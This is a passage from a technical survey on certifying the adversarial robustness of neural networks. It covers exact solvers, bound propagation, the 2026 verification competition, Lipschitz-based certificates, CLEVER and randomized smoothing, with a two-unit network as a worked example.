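On small networks, a solver can find the exact distance. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used an MNIST network with 72 hidden neurons. For each of ten images, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack towards each of the nine wrong labels, then used the Reluplex solver to search for the nearest image with that label, to within 0.001.

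In $\ell_\infty$, the solver finished 38 of the 90 searches. In those cases, the attack's distances averaged 0.042 and the exact distances averaged 0.038. The gap averaged about 12 percent per case, but in many cases the exact distance was 30 or 40 percent smaller than the attack's. The attack had stopped at local minima, often because it started in the wrong direction. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the true nearest misclassified input, gradient descent found that input. Moving the starting point randomly helped little.

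The attack was more reliable for comparing networks. On the 35 searches that the solver finished for both this network and an adversarially trained version, the average exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's average distance rose by a factor of 4.3, because its overestimates were similar on both networks and nearly cancelled out. Adversarial training still made the exact distance smaller in 7 of the 35 cases.

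Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, with about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nine small networks per dataset. They ran six attacks, added uniform random noise as a seventh, and kept the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance. This distance exceeded the exact one by an average of 4.1 percent on MNIST and 2.2 percent on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the difference was smaller than one step of an 8-bit pixel value for 98 percent of images.

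The overestimates were also predictable. A straight line fitted to the found distances explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the exact ones, and Marro and Lombardi suggest using this line to correct the estimates. A corrected estimate may be closer to the radius, but it can also fall below the radius, so it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

These results suggest that a good set of attacks comes close to the true radius on small networks. The evidence for large networks is weaker. The largest network in Marro and Lombardi's study had about 80,000 parameters, and none of its CIFAR-10 networks was more than 56 percent accurate. Both studies compute their gaps from cases the solver finished, which may be the easier ones.

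According to Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error*, earlier methods such as DeepFool have no error bound for individual inputs. They prove one for a simpler search, which follows the gradient from $x$ in a straight line until it meets the boundary. The bound holds only for inputs close enough to the boundary that the gradient at $x$ points almost directly at the nearest boundary point. How close they must be depends on how sharply the network's scores curve.

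### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a search misses nearby adversarial examples because the gradient gives it no useful direction. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke relied on this effect, but the scale of the scores alone can cause it.

Multiplying the two-unit network's output by 100 leaves the radius at $(2, 1)$ at 1.5 but raises the score difference there to 300. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the other class. That probability is now about $e^{-300}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then zero too, so PGD has no direction to follow. In DeepFool's step, the factor of 100 cancels, so the result is still 1.5.

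Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published defence, a CIFAR-10 network with very large scores. They allowed $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. Under PGD, the network kept 90.2 percent accuracy. When they divided its scores by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9 percent, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5 percent. FAB, which is unaffected by the scale of the scores, reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.3 percent. The PGD result had suggested that about 90 percent of the images had radii above 8/255, when almost none did.

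FAB avoids this form of masking because it uses only the direction of the gradient and the ratio of the score difference to the gradient's length. It would still fail if a defence made the direction uninformative, for instance with a preprocessing step that has no usable gradient. Marro and Lombardi warn that their results may not carry over to networks with other defences, so the gaps of 2 to 4 percent are weak evidence about networks with masked gradients.

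## Exact radii and lower bounds from solvers and bound propagation

Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, a lower bound on the radius requires a proof that covers every input in a ball. For a ReLU network, a complete verifier can account for every linear piece inside the ball and, given enough time, find the exact radius. Bound propagation, which computes guaranteed ranges for the network's values layer by layer, is much faster but usually certifies a radius smaller than the exact one. The best current verifiers combine both methods.

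### On/off choices and NP-completeness

Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and an $\ell_\infty$ ball only sets a minimum and a maximum for each coordinate. Checking whether any input in the ball with a given on/off pattern changes the prediction is therefore a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly. But $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ patterns.

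Marro and Lombardi's NP-completeness result concerns robustness, but Katz and colleagues had already stated that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. The easy part of the proof is that a single linear program can confirm that a proposed pattern contains a counterexample. The other part relies on networks that encode logic problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that encode 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$".

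Such a network can let each input $x_i$ vary between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The unit $\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$ then equals 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable compute $x_i - \mathrm{relu}(2x_i - 1)$, which is zero only when $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. An input makes all these quantities zero exactly when it is a satisfying assignment, so proving that no such input exists proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. An algorithm that verified every ReLU network efficiently could therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP efficiently.

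Reluplex, the solver from Katz and colleagues, avoids most of the $2^n$ cases on ordinary networks. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first treats them as unrelated. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. Reluplex then looks for a pair that breaks the ReLU rule, such as an input of −1 with an output of 2, and changes one of the two values. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after it has repaired the same pair five times. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, and Reluplex often needed to split on only about 10 percent of them.

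### The mixed-integer encoding

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, leave the on/off choices to a general-purpose solver for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input $z$ and output $y = \max(z, 0)$, and suppose that $z$ stays between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ throughout the ball. A new variable $a$ equals 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

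$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the third constraint forces $y = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the fourth constraint becomes $y \le z$, so $y = z$, and the first requires $z \ge 0$. A unit that is either on or off throughout the ball is stable and doesn't need the variable $a$.

The two-unit network from earlier has $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ and $g = h_1 - h_2 + 1$. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1 around the input $(2,1)$, $x_1$ ranges from 1 to 3 and $x_2$ from 0 to 2. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive, so $h_1$ is stable. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −1 to 3, so $h_2$ needs a binary variable $a$. With $a = 0$, the smallest possible $g$ is 3, at $(1,1)$. With $a = 1$, $g = 2x_2 + 1$, which is at least 1. Since $g$ is always positive,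 no input in the ball changes the prediction.

The limits $l$ and $u$ strongly affect speed. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with a quick method, then use a slower method that gives tighter limits only for units that might still be unstable. On one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they replaced $l$ and $u$ with a single symmetric limit, as several earlier encodings had done, the average rose to 4,598 seconds.

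For every test image, the verifier either found an adversarial example for that network or proved that none existed. At an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1, 4.38 percent of the images were misclassified or had an adversarial example, while PGD, the gradient attack, had found 4.11 percent. The gap was much wider for a network of the same design that Tjeng and colleagues tested at a distance of 0.4, where the exact figure was 48.98 percent and PGD found only 39.22 percent.

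### From yes/no answers to a radius

Bosman and colleagues ran a binary search with a complete verifier. This works because a larger ball around an input contains every smaller one, so a proof of robustness at one radius also holds at all smaller radii.

On the two-unit network, suppose the verifier has proved robustness at 1 and found a counterexample at 1.6, such as $(2, -0.6)$. It then proves robustness at 1.3 and 1.45, finds a counterexample at 1.525, and proves robustness at 1.4875. The radius therefore lies between 1.4875 and 1.525, and each further check halves the interval. A mixed-integer solver can instead minimise the distance to a misclassified input directly.

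Larger balls usually take longer to check because more units are unstable in them. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to a collision-avoidance network at five distances. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. For another, Reluplex proved robustness at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05, so the radius lies between the two. If a verifier runs out of time at some distance, the search cannot use that result to narrow the interval.

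### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ around $(2,1)$, the input to $h_1$ lies between $3 - 2r$ and $3 + 2r$, and the input to $h_2$ between $1 - 2r$ and $1 + 2r$. For $r \le 1.5$, the smallest possible $h_1$ is $3 - 2r$ and the largest possible $h_2$ is $1 + 2r$, so

$$g \ge (3 - 2r) - (1 + 2r) + 1 = 3 - 4r.$$

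This is positive for every $r$ below 0.75. The certified radius is therefore 0.75, half the true radius of 1.5.

The loss comes from treating the two units as independent. $h_1$ is smallest only when $x_1 = 2 - r$, and $h_2$ is largest only when $x_1 = 2 + r$, so no single input achieves both. In a deep network, a range that is too wide at one layer also widens the ranges at the next.

### Linear relaxation

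Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly avoid much of this loss by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. They can then express the output in terms of the original inputs, so terms from different units cancel. In the example, if $r \le 0.5$, both units are on throughout the ball and the two $x_1$ terms cancel. This leaves $g = 2x_2 + 1$, which gives the exact minimum of $3 - 2r$.

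For larger $r$, $h_2$ is unstable, and no linear function matches it over the whole ball. Because $h_2$ lowers $g$, the method needs an upper bound on it. The tightest linear one is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at $l$ and $u$:

$$h_2 \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad z = x_1 - x_2, \quad l = 1 - 2r, \quad u = 1 + 2r.$$

Tjeng and colleagues point out that the mixed-integer encoding turns into a relaxation of this kind if $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1. Putting the line into the formula for $g$ gives

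$$g \ge (x_1 + x_2) - \frac{1+2r}{4r}\,(x_1 - x_2 - 1 + 2r) + 1.$$

For $r$ between 0.5 and 1.5, the right-hand side is smallest at the corner $(2-r,\, 1-r)$, where it equals $3.5 - 3r$. This minimum is positive for $r < 7/6$, so the certified radius rises to about 1.17.

The rest of the loss comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU. At that corner, the true value of $h_2$ is 1, but the line allows $r + 0.5$. This gap grows with $r$, so the bound falls by 3 for each unit of $r$ while the true minimum falls by only 2.

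A unit that raises the output needs a lower bound instead. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays at or below the ReLU, and the best $\alpha$ depends on the rest of the network. The α-CROWN variant adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible.

Relaxation can still give loose bounds on networks that were not trained for verification. Tjeng and colleagues compared several fast methods of the time with exact distances on small MNIST networks. The best $\ell_\infty$ lower bound averaged less than half the exact distance, and the gap grew with network depth.

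### Branch and bound

Branch and bound recovers the lost information by dividing the problem. *FocusBranch* (2026), which applies the technique to changes in a limited number of pixels, sets out the basic procedure:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the current subproblem, starting with the whole ball.
2. If the bound is positive, the subproblem is safe and needs no more work.
3. If the bound is not positive, look for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
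4. Otherwise, split the subproblem into smaller ones that together cover it, and repeat.

If no subproblems remain, the verifier has proved robustness. A split can either cut the ball into smaller regions, which suits networks with few inputs, or fix an unstable ReLU as on or off.

Splitting on $h_2$ makes the certified radius exact. When $h_2$ is on, $g = 2x_2 + 1 \ge 3 - 2r$, and when it is off, $g = x_1 + x_2 + 1 \ge 4 - 2r$. Both bounds are positive for every $r$ below 1.5. At $r = 1.5$, the first bound reaches zero at the point $(2, -0.5)$, which is on the decision boundary. One split is enough because $h_2$ is the only unstable unit.

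| Method | Lower bound on $g$, for $r$ from 0.5 to 1.5 | Bound at $r = 1$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $3 - 4r$ | −1 | 0.75 |
| Linear relaxation | $3.5 - 3r$ | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Relaxation with a split on $h_2$ | $3 - 2r$ | 1 | 1.5 |

The bound for the "off" case is lower than it needs to be. The bound of $4 - 2r$ comes from the corner $(2-r,\, 1-r)$, where $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ and $h_2$ is on, so this corner does not belong to the "off" case at all. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, ordinary bound propagation has no way to pass on the condition that a split imposes. β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Since $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ whenever $h_2$ is off, adding $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ can only lower the expression, so

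$$g \ge x_1 + x_2 + 1 + \beta\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

With $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side becomes $2x_1 + 1$, which is at least $5 - 2r$. This is the exact minimum for the "off" case when $r$ is between 0.5 and 1.5. The improvement was unnecessary for the two-unit network, but in a large network a tighter bound can avoid many further splits. The verifier adjusts $\beta$ together with the slopes $\alpha$ and can process many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

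Results from the 2026 competition give an idea of how much splitting adds. The baseline tool SuperSimple runs an attack and then linear relaxation, with no splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold in the competition's collision-avoidance problems, while three tools that use branch and bound proved all 139.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Training can also make a network easier to verify. Adversarial training uses an attack to estimate the worst loss in the ball, and the estimate may be too low. Certified training instead uses bound propagation to compute an upper bound on that loss, and minimises the bound.

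*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. The radius used in training grows from zero to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 epochs. After training, the program computes lower bounds on the true class's margin over each of the other nine classes, at 14 distances between 0 and 16/255. An image's certified radius is the largest of these distances at which all nine bounds are positive.

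Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one trained adversarially and one with certified training, both for $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.1.

| | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unstable ReLUs, out of 4,804 | 546 | 121 |
| Average verification time per image | 136 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Error on unaltered test images | 0.96% | 1.89% |
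| Error under the worst change of up to 0.1 | between 4.21% and 7.21% | 4.38% |

Certified training made verification about 40 times faster and allowed it to settle every image, but it nearly doubled the error on unaltered images. It did not clearly make the network more robust, because the adversarially trained network's true worst-case error may be slightly lower than 4.38 percent or considerably higher.

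Accuracy falls as the training radius grows. Certified networks of this design misclassified 1.89 percent of unaltered digits when trained for a radius of 0.1, 4.23 percent for 0.2, 11.40 percent for 0.3 and 26.13 percent for 0.4.

Papers on certified training usually report results at a few standard radii. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. Ladner and colleagues report recent results at the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet radii for networks trained with MTL-IBP, whose loss combines adversarial examples with interval bounds. They used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the methods described above, and allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image.

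| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

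Networks with ordinary training correctly classify well over 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images. Training for a radius of 8/255, a change of 8 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, lowers accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, and the resulting network has a certificate at that radius for only about a third of the images.

The timeouts also make some comparisons uncertain. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is nearly 6 points lower than the standard one's, but the wide network may be more robust and merely harder to verify. If all the images that timed out are robust, robust accuracy is 74.6 percent for the wide network and 72.6 percent for the standard one.

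Verification has become a substantial part of the computing this research requires. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) computed certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet on a cluster with four H100 data-centre GPUs per machine.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in the annual VNN-COMP competition since 2020. In the 2026 edition, 13 tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, most of them with a single GPU. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each incorrect result. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool in each group received 100, for a maximum total of 2,400.

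*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first among seven tools. That tool won again in 2026.

| Tool | Score in 2026 | Problems solved in 2026 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 92% | did not enter |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 79% | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 78% | 2 |

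Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the verifier Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, a coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the code. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, mixed-integer solving and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on the GPU. It had no incorrect results, and it solved one more TinyImageNet problem than α,β-CROWN. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh.

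Verification of the collision-avoidance networks has become much faster. Reluplex took almost three hours per network on average where it proved the property about distant and much slower aircraft. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

The solved share of 94 percent still makes the results for image classifiers look too good. Almost a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of these problems, but its results on the main image problems were more mixed. A dash means that Ladner and colleagues do not state the radius.

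| Image problems | Parameters | Inputs | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved or incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | – | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | – | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 1 to 15 pixel levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
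| Networks with certified training | – | 3,072 or more | 1/255 to 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | – | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These shares do not describe typical images. The organisers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer problems left out images that simple linear relaxation could certify, and the certified-training problems were deliberately chosen to include many images on which earlier runs had timed out. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and only about 60 percent accurate.

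The VGG-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel, and a ball in which only a few pixels vary is much easier to verify, so the result may be less impressive than it looks for a network with 138 million parameters. For traffic signs, no tool proved robustness for any image. Verifiers can therefore handle networks with millions of parameters, but mostly for very small balls or for networks trained to be verifiable. Researchers who need certificates for larger networks often use bounds that take less computation, such as those based on Lipschitz constants. One group of image problems covers a distribution shift produced by a generative model instead of a ball of pixel changes.

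### Rounding errors and incorrect proofs

Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore produce slightly different scores, and a proof about the network in exact arithmetic may not hold for either program. The verifier's own calculations can also contain rounding errors. Katz and colleagues repaired Reluplex's main table of equations whenever the accumulated error exceeded one millionth, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct proofs.

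Earlier competitions dealt with rounding by accepting counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. As a result, if a network was robust in a ball but not in a slightly larger one, one tool could correctly prove robustness while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the ball.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the ball. The organisers run it through a fixed version of standard software and check the resulting scores. If the scores violate the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and overrides any reported proof. If they fall short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives its points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds, and results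 very close to the boundary may still depend on the software version.

Rounding errors usually have little effect on a radius. On the two-unit network, the smallest $g$ in the ball is $3 - 2r$, which is below 0.0001 only when $r$ is above 1.49995. Rounding errors of that size would therefore make only the last 0.00005 of the radius uncertain. They matter more in networks whose scores change very slowly with distance. The PyRAT tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a computer program and verifies its code. It also includes 912 test programs with known answers, which can reveal when a verifier is wrong.

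Programming errors can also produce false proofs, which are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. One group of competition problems therefore contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks seldom find. On these 60 problems, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and NeuralSAT gave eight.

The transformer problems have no such safeguard. The tool ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 of them, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of ACT's claims, but the organisers of these problems had removed images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the problems may not reveal unsound verifiers. The competition's longer-term goal is to require verifiers to output their proofs of robustness so that a separate program can check them.

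## Lower bounds for large networks from Lipschitz constants and random noise

Complete verifiers and bound propagation have to account for how the ReLUs behave inside a ball, which limits the size of the networks and balls they can handle. Two other approaches avoid this and need less computation. One uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's scores can change between any two inputs. The other, randomized smoothing, replaces the network's prediction with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input.

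### Margin divided by a Lipschitz constant

A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in a given norm if $|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_p$ for any two inputs. With two classes, let $g$ be the score difference, and take an input where $g(x) > 0$. Then

$$g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - L\,\|\delta\|_p,$$

which is positive whenever $\|\delta\|_p < g(x)/L$. The certified radius is therefore $g(x)/L$. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both $g(x)$ and $L$ by ten, so the radius stays the same.

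The smallest valid $L$ is the largest dual norm that the gradient of $g$ reaches anywhere. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the certificate equals the exact radius. With more classes, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compute this bound for the predicted class against every other class and keep the smallest, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. If only an $\ell_2$ constant $L$ for the whole list of scores is available, the difference between two scores has a constant of at most $\sqrt2\,L$. The certified radius is then the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$, as Delattre and Cao (2025) give it in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*.

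The two-unit network, $g = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2) + 1$, has $g = 3$ at the input $(2,1)$. Its gradient is $(0,2)$, $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$ or $(0,0)$, depending on which units are on. For an $\ell_\infty$ radius, the dual norm is $\ell_1$, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest $\ell_1$ norm of these gradients, which is 2. The certified radius is $3/2 = 1.5$, which equals the exact radius. This calculation required listing every linear region, and Delattre and Cao note that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard in general.

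### Why multiplying layer constants loses so much

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a quick upper bound on the network's constant. In $\ell_\infty$, changing both inputs by up to $r$ changes each hidden unit by up to $2r$, and subtracting one unit from the other can double that to $4r$. The product is 4, so the certified radius is only 0.75. Interval bounds gave the same radius because they also treat the two units as independent.

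In $\ell_2$, the first layer's weight matrix, with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, stretches every vector by exactly $\sqrt2$, and the output weights $(1,-1)$ have length $\sqrt2$. The product is 2, which equals the largest $\ell_2$ length of the gradient, so the bound is exact and the certified radius is again 1.5.

Most weight matrices stretch some directions much more than others, and the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants treats these directions as if they always lined up, and the error compounds with depth. Delattre and Cao give the example of a 110-layer linear network whose true constant is about 235, while the product of its layer constants is about 10 billion.

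### Networks built to have a constant of 1

The usual remedy is to give every layer an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which keeps the whole network's constant at or below 1. Running the network once then gives both the prediction and a certified radius, the margin divided by $\sqrt2$. Layers that shrink some directions also meet the limit, but they reduce the margin, and the radius is still computed as if the network's constant were 1. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

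Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. Earlier networks computed an orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained one at every step, for instance with a formula that requires a matrix inverse. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead update the orthogonal matrix $X$ directly:

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A.$$

The exponential of such a matrix $A$ is always orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. Large networks train with small steps, so $A$ is small and a few terms of the series, such as $I + A + \tfrac12A^2$, approximate the exponential well. The errors accumulate, so the program resets $X$ to the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each pass through the training data.

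LipNeXt also uses no convolutions, the operations that most image classifiers use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

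LipNeXt's nonlinear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, whereas a ReLU is flat for all negative inputs.

Transformers, the architecture behind most large models, are harder to constrain. Delattre and Cao explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies functions of the input together. Researchers have designed versions with finite constants, but the known bounds grow with the length of the input sequence and are useless for sequences of thousands of items.

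### CLEVER estimates a constant by sampling

The global Lipschitz constant of a network trained in the ordinary way is usually too large to be useful. A local constant $L$, the largest gradient norm inside a ball of radius $R$ around the input, can be much smaller. The certified radius is then the smaller of $g(x)/L$ and $R$, because $L$ does not bound the gradient outside the ball.

Weng and colleagues estimate the local constant with a method called CLEVER. In their main experiments, it works as follows:

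1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the input, compute the size of the gradient of the score difference at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the 500 largest values. The fitted limit is the estimate of $L$.
4. Divide the score difference by this estimate, and cap the result at 5.

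The third step relies on extreme value theory. If the rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still describes CLEVER as a robustness estimate that is based on extreme value theory and does not depend on any attack.

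In 2018, CLEVER was fast enough to run on ImageNet networks, but verifiers were too slow. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CLEVER's $\ell_2$ scores averaged 0.072, while the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.195.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of the network. Suppose the two-unit network first rounds each input up to the next hundredth. Its radius at $(2,1)$ is still about 1.5, but its output is now a staircase with zero gradient at almost every point. Every sampled gradient would be zero, and CLEVER would return its maximum of 5. A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with very steep ramps, which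 give the function a Lipschitz constant. If the ramps are narrow enough, random sampling will almost certainly miss them.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who can see inside the network. They ran the rounding step but left it out when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues had done in their attacks. With this method, masking the gradient did not inflate the scores on a 121-layer ImageNet network: the average score towards the second most likely class was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

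This reply addresses masking that the user knows about, but Goodfellow also warned that numerical rounding inside a network can flatten the gradient without the user noticing, and CLEVER does not detect this. The estimate can also fail without masking. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, Weng and colleagues found that the $\ell_2$ score exceeded the distance to a known adversarial example for 15 to 25 percent of images, depending on the target class. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4 percent. In these cases the score was too high to be a lower bound, though usually not by much.

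The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the sampled values well for nearly all images, but even with a good fit, the samples could have missed a small region with a steep gradient. ImageNet inputs have 150,528 dimensions, and 512,000 random points cover very little of a ball in that space. CLEVER scores are therefore not certified radii, though they may help to compare networks.

### The randomized smoothing radius

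Randomized smoothing needs no information about the network's gradient or layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the input, and the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base network predicts most often:

$$\hat y_\sigma(x) = \arg\max_k \Pr\big[\hat y(x+\varepsilon) = k\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen and colleagues proved how large an $\ell_2$ radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the base network predicts A on a share $p > \tfrac12$ of noisy copies of $x$. If $x$ changes by $\delta$, the noisy copies are centred on $x+\delta$, and A still wins the vote as long as the network predicts A on more than half of them.

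The base network could be any function, so the bound must hold for the one that makes A's share at $x+\delta$ as small as possible while keeping it at $p$ around $x$. Moving the centre of the noise by $\delta$ makes points ahead in the direction of $\delta$ more likely and points behind less likely. The worst network therefore predicts A on the points farthest behind, up to a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and B beyond it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, implies that no other network is worse.

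Only the noise along $\delta$ now matters, and it is an ordinary one-dimensional bell curve. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For A to have share $p$ around $x$, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of $x$. Moving the centre forward by $\|\delta\|_2$ reduces A's share to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

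This is above one half exactly when the expression in brackets is positive, so the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. Under the same noise at $(2,1)$, the two-unit network classifies about 99.87 percent of noisy inputs as class A. This share corresponds to three standard deviations, so the radius is 1.5. It matches the base network's exact radius because the nearby boundary is straight.

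The formula is also a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues note that later work proved that $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$ for any base network. This function is zero where the vote is tied, so it acts like a score difference, and dividing it by its Lipschitz constant gives $R$.

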